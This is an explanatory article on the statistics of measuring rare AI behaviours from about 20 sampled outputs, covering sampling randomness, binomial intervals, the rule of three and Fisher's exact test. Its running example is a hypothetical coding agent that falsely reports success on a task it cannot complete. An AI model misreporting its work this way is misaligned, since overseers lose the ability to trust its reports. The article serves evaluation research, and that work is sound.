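# Comparing how often AI models show a rare behaviour when only a few outputs are sampled

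## Why a model's behaviour is measured as a rate

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give different responses to the same prompt. It may make a false claim in one conversation and avoid it in the next. One conversation is therefore weak evidence of how often a model does something, so researchers send the prompt many times and report the share of responses that show the behaviour.

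This works well with thousands of responses. Much AI safety research uses far fewer, perhaps 20 for each version of a model, and the behaviour being studied appears in only a few of them or in none. Much of any difference between two versions is then due to chance.

Suppose a research team gives a coding agent (a language model that works in a loop, running programs and reading the results) a task it cannot complete, and checks whether it reports success anyway. The team runs the standard version of the model 20 times and a retrained version 20 times. The standard version falsely reports success in 2 runs and the retrained version in 7. The retrained version did so more often in these 40 runs, but the team wants to know whether that would also be true in runs it did not make.

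A few words have fixed meanings in what follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| output | one response, or one complete agent run, that a model produces for a given prompt | one attempt at the task |
| k | the number of outputs drawn for each prompt | 20 |
| arm | one of the conditions under comparison, such as a model, a training method or a prompt wording | the standard version; the retrained version |
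| count | the number of outputs in an arm that show the behaviour | 2 and 7 |
| true rate | the share that would show the behaviour if the team drew outputs without end under the same procedure | unknown in both arms |
| judge | the person, rule or model that decides whether an output shows the behaviour | whoever reads the agent's final message |
| procedure | everything that produced a number: prompts, model version, sampling settings, judge, exclusions and analysis | all of the above |

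The team wants to know the true rate, and the observed 10% and 35% are only evidence about it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes a model's score on a question as a fixed mean plus a random part. Anthropic's short companion to that paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), describes the mean as the average score over infinitely many repeats of the same question. For a behaviour that an output either shows or doesn't, that mean is the true rate.

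A true rate depends on the measurement procedure as well as the model. A judge who wrongly flags one in twenty harmless outputs will report a rate near 5% for a model that never misbehaves, even if the team samples many outputs.

### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

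probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when high and concentrates them on the top-scoring token when low. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The raw scores are the same in every row below.

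| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Suppose the behaviour under study is denying the request. Its true rate is 0.1%, 1.9% or 7.9% depending on the sampling temperature, a setting unrelated to what the model learned. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret if the temperature isn't reported.

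The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers determined entirely by a starting value, the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software picks the same tokens. Users of commercial models have only partial control over this. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that the seed is random by default and that fixing it gives repeatable outputs only on a "best effort" basis. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs and warns that OpenAI's changes to model configurations can alter them. Fixing the seed would also defeat the purpose of repeated sampling, because 20 outputs from one seed would be identical if repeatability were perfect.

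A model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token and the outputs should in theory be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

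The cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes the changed tokens to last-digit differences that reverse the order of two nearly equal top scores. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out the same, though in a separate speed test the rewritten software took 42 seconds on a job that normally takes 26. The same noise may also matter above temperature zero because, as *Beyond Reproducibility*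 (2026) points out, it shifts the token probabilities.

Even if temperature zero gave perfectly repeatable outputs, it would be a poor setting for studying rare behaviour. In the customer-support example, the agent would look up the order every time, and nobody would learn that at temperature 1 it denies about one request in fifty. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the low temperature is what is being studied, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can bias the result. Several current models no longer let users choose the temperature anyway. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature out of their requests. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message showing that the model accepted only the default value of 1.

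Agents add sources of variation that no sampling setting, including a fixed seed, can control. A different token can change a search query, which returns a different page and changes the rest of the run. Hydari and Iqbal also list live databases, changing web pages, timeouts and the clock.

### The binomial model

If each output shows the behaviour with some probability p, the true rate, then probability theory gives the chance of every possible count. Consider one particular sequence of n outputs in which x show the behaviour and n − x do not. Its probability is p multiplied by itself x times, times (1 − p) multiplied by itself n − x times. Many sequences share the same count, and C(n,x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n outputs show the behaviour. So

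P(X = x) = C(n,x) p^x (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here X is the count, and n is the number of outputs in the arm, equal to k when the arm uses a single prompt. At a true rate of 10%, for instance, the chance of exactly 2 in 20 is 190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸, or about 29%. Adding up such terms gives the chances for whole ranges of counts:

| True rate | 2 or fewer of 20 | 3 to 6 of 20 | 7 or more of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
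| 10% | 68% | 32% | 0.2% |
| 22.5% | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| 35% | 1% | 40% | 58% |

The middle row is the relevant one for the coding agent, because the team saw 9 false reports in 40 runs, or 22.5%. If both versions had that true rate, about one arm in seven would have 2 or fewer false reports, and about one in seven would have 7 or more.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent and that the true rate stays fixed while the team collects them. Outputs are independent if, once the true rate is known, the result of one gives no information about the result of another. A shared seed breaks independence, and so does an agent that leaves files behind for the next run to find. Miller notes that pooling answers to several different prompts also breaks it. The true rate can change without the team noticing if the provider updates the model during collection.

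Neither assumption holds exactly, but both are usually close enough to be useful for repeated calls with one prompt, one model version and fresh random draws. Stating them lets a reader check them. The binomial is about the simplest statistical model that makes its assumptions explicit. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that explicit statistical models make benchmark results more accurate and reliable.

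### Null hypothesis, p-value, power and confidence interval

The null hypothesis is that retraining made no difference, so both versions have the same true rate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the team's if the null hypothesis is true. Fisher's exact test keeps the total at 9 false reports and calculates how likely each split between the two arms of 20 would be by chance. The splits at least as extreme as the observed 2–7 are 2–7 itself, 1–8, 0–9 and the reverse of each, and together they have a probability of about 0.13. Researchers conventionally declare a difference when the p-value is at or below 0.05, so this team would not declare one.

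The p-value of 0.13 is calculated by assuming that the two versions have the same true rate, so it is not the probability that they do, though people often read it that way. Suppose a clerical error meant that the team had run the standard version in both arms. The true rates would certainly be identical, yet a split of 2 and 7 would still give a p-value of 0.13. Working out the probability that the rates are equal would require an estimate, made independently of the counts, of how likely retraining was to matter. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference or the chance that a second study would agree.

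A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the versions are alike. How much it shows depends on power, the probability that the test declares a difference when a stated difference exists. If the true rates were 10% and 35%, Fisher's test at the 5% level with 20 outputs per arm would declare a difference only about 36% of the time, so the team would usually miss a real difference between the retrained version and the original.

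A confidence interval gives a range for the true rate instead of a yes-or-no answer. If 7 of 20 outputs show the behaviour, a standard exact method gives a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 59%. If 2 of 20 do, the interval is roughly 1% to 32%. Over many repeated studies, at least 95% of the intervals this method produces would contain the true rate, but this does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

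A more familiar method takes the observed share, s, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. Miller recommends this kind of interval for evaluations with many questions, where averages closely follow a bell curve. For 2 of 20, the interval runs from −3% to 23%, even though a rate cannot be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against such bell-curve methods for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Exact methods are therefore better suited to samples of 20.

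### Why the counts are so small

The obvious remedy is to draw more outputs. One-paragraph answers to a chat prompt are often cheap, so a team that stops at 20 should probably say why. Agent runs can cost much more. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a hypothetical but ordinary long run that reads two million tokens and writes a hundred thousand would cost $20, and the 40 runs in the example would cost $800. Anthropic charges much less for text that the model has recently processed, so heavy reuse could bring the total closer to $200. But few studies are limited to one prompt and two arms. Ten prompts and five models, at 20 outputs each, make 1,000 runs, which would cost up to $20,000.

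Someone then has to judge the outputs. If a person needs 15 minutes to read an agent's log and decide whether its final claim was false, 40 runs take ten hours and 1,000 runs take more than six working weeks. Using another model as the judge is faster, but the team has to check its judgements for errors.

The behaviour is also often rare, because developers train their models to avoid the things that safety researchers look for. At a true rate of 1%, an arm of 20 outputs has an 82% chance of containing no cases. A team that wanted to see 7 cases, as in the retrained arm of the example, would need 700 outputs on average, which would cost $14,000 for one arm at $20 a run.

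## What a count out of 20 says about a single rate

When 2 of 20 outputs show the behaviour, the usual interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, extends below zero. When none of the 20 do, the observed share s is 0, so the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), is also 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that 20 outputs without the behaviour prove the model never shows it.

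Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for several models on a public test of 20 questions, in which an agent has to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools that each type one letter. Some of the textbook intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

Textbooks warn about this, and *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) collects the warnings from 11 popular ones. A common one is to use the interval only if the expected numbers of cases and non-cases are both at least 5, which for 20 outputs means a true rate between 25% and 75%. Researchers can't check this condition because they don't know the true rate.

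The textbook 95% interval does not become steadily more reliable as the sample grows. Brown and colleagues calculated that, at a true rate of 0.5%, the interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but 79.2% of the time with 592. With the extra observation, the interval around a count of 1, which is a common result at that rate, ends just below 0.5% and so misses the true rate.

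### Three intervals that work for small counts

James Hanley's McGill University course notes, *The 'proportion' parameter (π)* (2022), trace the repair to the American mathematician Edwin Wilson. In 1927 Wilson objected that the usual method treats the true rate as varying around the estimate, when in fact the estimate varies around the true rate. He proposed finding the true rates that would make the observed share an unusually unlucky result, and taking the interval between them.

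In practice this means using the standard error that a candidate true rate p would produce, in place of the one computed from the observed share. The limits of the Wilson interval are the two values of p that solve

|s − p| = z √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With x for the count, the solution is

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

With z = 1.96, z² is 3.84. For 7 of 20, the centre of the interval is (7 + 1.92)/(20 + 3.84) = 8.92/23.84, or 37.4%. The number under the root is 7 × 13/20 + 0.96 = 5.51, and its square root is 2.35. The half-width is therefore 1.96 × 2.35/23.84, or 19.3 percentage points, and the interval runs from 18.1% to 56.7%. The centre is above the observed 35% because the formula moves the estimate towards one half. For 0 of 20, the same formula gives an interval from 0% to 16.1%.

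Wilson still relied on the bell curve to judge how unlucky a result would be. In 1934 Clopper and Pearson replaced it with the binomial probabilities themselves. Their lower limit is the true rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of 2.5%. Their upper limit is the rate at which a count that low or lower would have the same probability:

Σ C(n,j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.025, summed over j from x to n, for the lower limit

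Σ C(n,j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.025, summed over j from 0 to x, for the upper limit

At a count of 0, the lower limit is 0. Other counts have no neat solution, but the limits can be found by trial and error. For a count of 7, the probability of 7 or more cases in 20 is 2.2% at a true rate of 15% and 3.0% at 16%. It reaches 2.5% at 15.4%, which is the lower limit. The probability of 7 or fewer cases is 2.6% at a true rate of 59% and 2.1% at 60%, and it reaches 2.5% at the upper limit of 59.2%. This is the "standard exact method" behind the interval of 15% to 59% given earlier.

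The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the true rate that describes what the team believes before it sees any outputs, and updates it with the count. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After x cases in n outputs, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), with density proportional to p^x (1 − p)^(n−x)

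For 7 of 20, a uniform prior gives a Beta(8, 14) posterior for the rate, with a mean of 8/22, or 36.4%. The central 95% of this distribution runs from 18.1% to 57.0%. Readers can check this range with binomial sums, because the probability that the rate lies below p equals the probability of 8 or more cases in 21 outputs when the true rate is p. At p = 18.1%, that probability is 2.5%.

Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% Bayesian interval, or credible interval, has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if one accepts the prior.

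The table gives all three for the counts that matter here.

| Count out of 20 | Observed share | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 3.0% to 30.4% |
| 3 | 15% | 5.2% to 36.0% | 3.2% to 37.9% | 5.4% to 36.3% |
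| 4 | 20% | 8.1% to 41.6% | 5.7% to 43.7% | 8.2% to 41.9% |
| 5 | 25% | 11.2% to 46.9% | 8.7% to 49.1% | 11.3% to 47.2% |
| 6 | 30% | 14.5% to 51.9% | 11.9% to 54.3% | 14.6% to 52.2% |
| 7 | 35% | 18.1% to 56.7% | 15.4% to 59.2% | 18.1% to 57.0% |

The intervals are very wide. A true rate of 20% lies inside all three for every count from 1 to 7, so a team that sees 1 case and a team that sees 7 could be studying models that misbehave equally often. For the coding agent's counts of 2 and 7, the intervals overlap between about 18% and 30%. We can't tell from this overlap whether the two versions differ, because a comparison has to use both counts at once.

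### Which interval to report

Compared with the width of any of them, the differences between the three are small, but they matter somewhat for rare behaviours. One can work them out exactly by taking a true rate, listing the counts whose interval contains it, and adding up the probabilities of those counts. For a true rate of 5%:

| Method | Counts whose 95% interval contains 5% | Probability of getting such a count |
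|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 to 4 | 64% |
| Wilson | 0 to 2 | 92% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0 to 2 | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 3 | 98% |

None of these coverage probabilities is exactly 95%, because only 21 counts are possible and coverage therefore jumps as the true rate changes. Clopper and Pearson's method guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate and usually gives more. The Wilson and Beta intervals sometimes have slightly more than 95% coverage and sometimes slightly less. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one with a slightly different prior. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval or the uniform prior because, they argue, Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary.

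The wider interval can be justified for a behaviour that may be very rare. Brown and colleagues note that the coverage of Wilson's interval drops sharply at some true rates very close to 0 and 1. Suppose the true rate is 0.8%. The Wilson interval for a count of 1 starts at 0.9%, so the interval contains the true rate only when the count is 0, which has a probability of 85%. A team that wants to guard against understating a rare failure can reasonably accept an interval that is a percentage point or two wider. Whichever method the team chooses, it should name the method and give the count so that readers can compute the other intervals.

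### Zero cases in 20 outputs

Suppose a team runs an agent 20 times and sees no false reports. If the true rate is p, each run is clean with probability 1 − p, and all 20 are clean with probability (1 − p)^20. An agent that makes a false report in 5% of runs therefore has a 36% chance of making none in 20 runs. At a true rate of 10%, the chance is 12%.

To get an upper bound, take the largest true rate at which a clean sample would still have a probability of at least 5%. That rate solves

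(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root gives the exact answer, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for n = 20 is 13.9%. Taking logarithms gives a rule that one can apply without a calculator. The equation becomes n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. At n = 20 it gives 15%, a little above the exact figure.

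| Clean outputs, no cases | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The 13.9% is lower than the 16.8% in the Clopper–Pearson column above, although both are labelled "95%". The two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above the upper limit and a 2.5% chance that it is below the lower one. At a count of 0 the lower limit is 0, and no rate can be below it, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out. The one-sided bound, which gives the 13.9%, allows the whole 5% at the upper end. Either is legitimate if the team chooses it in advance and says which it used.

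The bound falls slowly, because halving it takes twice as many clean outputs. It takes 59 to bring the bound below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. At $20 an agent run, 299 runs would cost almost $6,000. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to a detector of AI-written text. To show with 95% confidence that the detector wrongly flags fewer than one human-written document in a thousand, an auditor would need to test 2,995 such documents without a false alarm.

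A single case changes the interval abruptly. If none of the first 20 outputs shows the behaviour but the 21st does, the Clopper–Pearson interval goes from 0%–16.8% to 0.1%–23.8%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses these intervals for harmful model outputs, describes such jumps as samples accumulate. Its lower bound stays at zero until a harmful output appears. One confirmed case raises that bound only slightly, but it establishes that the model can produce the behaviour.

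### "Did not" and "less than 14% of the time"

If the judge found the behaviour in none of the 20 outputs and read them correctly, then the model did not do it in those outputs, and no statistics are needed to say so. "The model does it less than 14% of the time" is an inference about outputs that nobody has drawn. It holds with 95% confidence, and only for the same procedure. Readers can easily conclude that the model never does it, which 20 outputs cannot show. A version of the agent with a true rate of 5% had a better than one-in-three chance of a perfect record in the test, but a company that runs it 10,000 times a day could get 500 false reports daily.

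The bound also doesn't imply that the next batch will be clean. With a uniform prior, the probability that another 20 outputs are also clean is 21/41, so the chance of at least one case is about 49%. That figure depends heavily on the prior, but one clean batch is clearly weak evidence that later outputs will be clean.

The inference also requires conditions that the observation alone doesn't. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* lists several for its own audit. The auditor must fix the sample size beforehand, and the items must be independent, which a shared author or a shared line of prompts can undermine. Fixing the size matters because a team that keeps drawing batches will eventually get a clean one. At a true rate of 15%, a single batch of 20 is clean about 4% of the time, but at least one of ten batches is clean about 33% of the time. A team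 that reported only that batch would claim an upper bound of 13.9%, which is below the true rate.

The upper bound on the rate of false reports also depends on how many the judge misses. If it misses half, a sample of 20 with no flags gives an upper bound of 27.8%, double the 13.9% bound on the rate of flagged outputs.

### Hanley and Lippman-Hand

The argument came into general use through medicine. In 1983 James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record so far, a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatality. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) credit the rule of three to both Hanley and Lippman-Hand's paper and a 1981 note by Louis.

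They also retell its main example. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent to make scans clearer, and the standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. If the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

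If the old model's rate was low, finding no cases in 20 outputs from the retrained model gives almost no information about whether the retraining worked. An unchanged model would usually produce no cases in 20 outputs either.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations that reported no blood-vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the number of patients in the series. Eypasch and colleagues explain that the limit is higher for a small series because there is less evidence, not because the operation was more dangerous there. The report on one series called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix, which they considered premature or even irresponsible if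 the claim rested on a single study.

Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, observed that the usual approximate methods cannot handle zero events and that clinical studies commonly gave no interval in such cases. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls the 1983 discussion seminal and discusses the same problem in reliability engineering, where engineers need a failure rate above zero for a component that has never failed.

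### Using what is already known

The rule of three uses only the clean sample. Winkler and colleagues think this ignores too much other information. In the contrast-agent example, they suppose that an expert expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior expresses that belief. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expert can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, far lower than the 1.8% limit from the rule of three.

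Supposedly neutral priors give different results when the count is zero. After 0 of 20, the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 13.3%. With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which Brown and colleagues favour, that limit is 9.0%. Other symmetric beta priors can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. All of these priors also give even odds, before any data, that the rate is above 50%, which nobody believes about a serious drug reaction.

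Bowyer and colleagues defend the uniform prior because it lets the results determine the error bars, whereas a prior based on expectations may be arbitrary or wrong. That concern is serious for samples of 20. Suppose a team treats its experience with earlier models as equivalent to seeing one case in 100 outputs, a Beta(1, 99) prior. Before testing the new model, the team is 95% sure that the rate is below 3.0%. After 20 clean outputs, it is 95% sure that the rate is below 2.5%. Nearly all of that confidence came from the earlier models. If the new model differs from them, which may be why the team is testing it, the 2.5% is misleading. A team that uses such a prior should also report the 95% upper bound based on the new outputs alone, which is 13.9%.

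Winkler and colleagues also point out that, whatever the prior, an upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. Using that bound as the rate looks cautious, but it gives the baby only about a 2% chance of having the disorder, compared with about 5% using the average of a posterior based on expert advice.

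The same can happen with a judge. Suppose a team tests its judge on 20 outputs that a person has confirmed as harmless, and the judge flags none. The judge's false-positive rate could still be as high as 13.9%, which would produce nearly 3 false flags in 20 outputs. If the team assumes the rate is 13.9%, it will dismiss 2 flagged outputs from a new model as noise, when they may well be real.

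## Fisher's exact test on two arms of 20

Fisher's exact test compares the coding agent's two counts in a single calculation, which starts from a two-by-two table:

| | False report | No false report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Retrained version | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 9 | 31 | 40 |

Statisticians call the table's row and column totals its margins. The team fixed the row totals when it decided to run each version 20 times. The test treats the column totals as fixed too, although the team did not choose them.

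If retraining made no difference, the 9 false reports are equally likely to be any 9 of the 40 runs. There are C(40,9) = 273,438,880 ways to pick 9 runs from 40. The observed split, with 2 from the 20 standard runs and 7 from the 20 retrained runs, can happen in C(20,2) × C(20,7) = 190 × 77,520 = 14,728,800 ways. The probability of this split is therefore 14,728,800/273,438,880, or 5.4%.

In general, if the arms have n₁ and n₂ outputs and the total count is t, the probability that the first arm has a of the t cases is

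P(a | t) = C(n₁,a) C(n₂,t − a) / C(n₁ + n₂,t)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chances of card hands dealt from a shuffled pack.

The same formula follows from the binomial model, as Yates (1934), in *Contingency Tables Involving Small Numbers and the χ2 Test*, showed after Fisher suggested the idea to him. If both arms have true rate p, the probability of a cases in the first arm and b in the second is the product of two binomial terms:

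C(20,a) C(20,b) p^(a+b) (1 − p)^(40−a−b)

The 40 outputs together also follow a binomial distribution, so the probability of a total of t = a + b is

C(40,t) p^t (1 − p)^(40−t)

Dividing the probability of the split by the probability of the total gives the probability of the split once the total is known. The factors containing p cancel, which leaves the hypergeometric formula. We fix the total because the calculation then doesn't require the true rate, which is unknown. Statisticians have argued for decades over whether fixing the total is justified, but with equal arms it discards very little information. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, show that the total then gives essentially no information about which arm has the higher rate.

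### Two worked examples

The simpler case has no false reports in one arm and 5 in the other. There are C(40,5) = 658,008 ways to pick 5 runs from 40, and C(20,5) = 15,504 of them take all 5 from the second arm. The probability that all 5 fall in the second arm by chance is therefore 15,504/658,008 = 0.0236. No split with a total of 5 is more extreme in that direction, so this is also the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this far in the direction observed.

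A one-sided p-value suits a team that decided in advance to look only for an increase. Most teams would also report a decrease, so they need a two-sided p-value, which counts extreme results in both directions. According to *Fisher's Exact Test for Count Data*, the manual page for the test in the statistical language R, the two-sided p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all tables that are no more probable than the observed one. For 0–5, those tables are the observed one and its mirror image, 5–0, which has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.0236 = 0.047.

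For the coding agent, the total is 9 and there are ten possible splits. The five in which the retrained arm has more cases are:

| Standard–retrained | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 167,960 | 0.06% |
| 1–8 | 2,519,400 | 0.92% |
| 2–7 | 14,728,800 | 5.39% |
| 3–6 | 44,186,400 | 16.16% |
| 4–5 | 75,116,880 | 27.47% |

The other five are the same splits reversed. Adding up the first three rows gives a one-sided p-value of 17,416,160/273,438,880 = 0.064. Including their three mirror images gives a two-sided p-value of 0.127, reported earlier for this team as about 0.13.

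Doubling the tail probability works here because the arms are the same size. Swapping a and t − a in C(20,a) C(20,t − a) only reorders the product, so a split and its reverse have the same probability. Probabilities also fall as the split becomes more lopsided. The tables no more probable than the observed one are therefore those at least as lopsided, in either direction. If the two counts are equal or differ by 1, every possible table meets this condition and the p-value is 1.

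A team must choose between the one-sided and two-sided tests before it sees the counts. A split of 1–6 has a one-sided p-value of 0.046 and a two-sided p-value of 0.091, so a team that picks the direction after looking can declare a difference at the 0.05 level. It would have done the same for a split of 6–1, so its real chance of a false positive is twice what it reports.

### P-values for counts from 0 to 7

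The table gives the two-sided p-value for every pair of counts from 0 to 7, with 20 outputs in each arm. Swapping the arms doesn't change the p-value.

| Lower count | Higher: 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.487 | 0.231 | 0.106 | **0.047** | **0.020** | **0.008** |
| 1 | | 1 | 1 | 0.605 | 0.342 | 0.182 | 0.091 | **0.044** |
| 2 | | | 1 | 1 | 0.661 | 0.407 | 0.235 | 0.127 |
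| 3 | | | | 1 | 1 | 0.695 | 0.451 | 0.273 |
| 4 | | | | | 1 | 1 | 0.716 | 0.480 |
| 5 | | | | | | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 6 | | | | | | | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | | | | | | | | 1 |

Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, uses two arms of 20 with a total of 7 as an example. He gives 0.008 for a 0–7 split and 0.092 for 1–6. The second value is 0.0915 before rounding, and he apparently got 0.092 by doubling a value already rounded to 0.046.

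Only four of the 36 pairs, shown in bold, have p-values below 0.05. If one arm has no cases, the other needs at least 5 to get below 0.05, and if one arm has 1, the other needs at least 7. If the lower arm has 2 cases, the other needs 9 (p = 0.031), and if it has 3, the other needs 10 (p = 0.041). Both of those pairs are outside this table.

The gap between the counts is therefore a poor guide to the p-value on its own. A gap of 5 gives p = 0.047 for 0 vs 5, 0.091 for 1 vs 6 and 0.127 for 2 vs 7. A given gap is more likely to arise by chance as the true rate rises towards 50%, because counts then vary more from sample to sample. A reader who sees only "25 percentage points more" in an abstract can't tell which of these three results it describes.

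### One relabelled output

Suppose that in one of the standard version's two false reports, the coding agent wrote that the task was complete, then mentioned two lines later that it had skipped a failing test. The judge called this a false report, but a colleague who rereads the log thinks the agent disclosed the problem. If the team accepts the colleague's view, the split changes from 2–7 to 1–7 and the p-value falls from 0.127 to 0.044. The team can now declare a difference, even though the models and the sampled outputs are the same.

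The same can happen in the other direction. The table below shows the effect of changing one label, starting from the smallest higher count that reaches 0.05 for each lower count.

| Split | P-value | One more case in the lower arm | One fewer case in the higher arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.047 | 1–5: 0.182 | 0–4: 0.106 |
| 1–7 | 0.044 | 2–7: 0.127 | 1–6: 0.091 |
| 2–9 | 0.031 | 3–9: 0.082 | 2–8: 0.065 |
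| 3–10 | 0.041 | 4–10: 0.096 | 3–9: 0.082 |

Each of these results stops being significant if the higher arm has one fewer case or the lower arm has one more. A 0–6 split stays significant with one fewer case in the higher arm, but not with one more in the lower arm. Among pairs of counts up to 7, only 0–7 keeps a p-value at or below 0.05 whichever single label changes.

A judge that is right 97.5% of the time makes one mistake in 40 outputs on average, so a wrong label is a realistic possibility. To guard against this, the team can have the judge label outputs without knowing which arm they came from, and settle borderline cases before anyone computes a p-value. If some labels remain doubtful, the team can report the p-value under each possible labelling. For the coding agent, that would be "0.044 or 0.127, depending on one run".

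Excluding outputs can cause the same problem. A 1–6 split has a p-value of 0.091. If one of the retrained version's clean runs turns out to have crashed and the team drops it, the counts become 1 of 20 against 6 of 19. The retrained version's observed rate rises only from 30% to 31.6%, but R's p-value falls to 0.044.

The drop comes from how R defines the two-sided p-value, which includes only tables that are no more probable than the observed one. With unequal arms, the observed split and its reverse have different probabilities. The observed split has a probability of 3.5%, while the reverse, with 6 cases in the standard arm and 1 in the retrained arm, has a probability of 4.8%, so R leaves it out. Doubling the one-sided p-value gives 0.077 instead.

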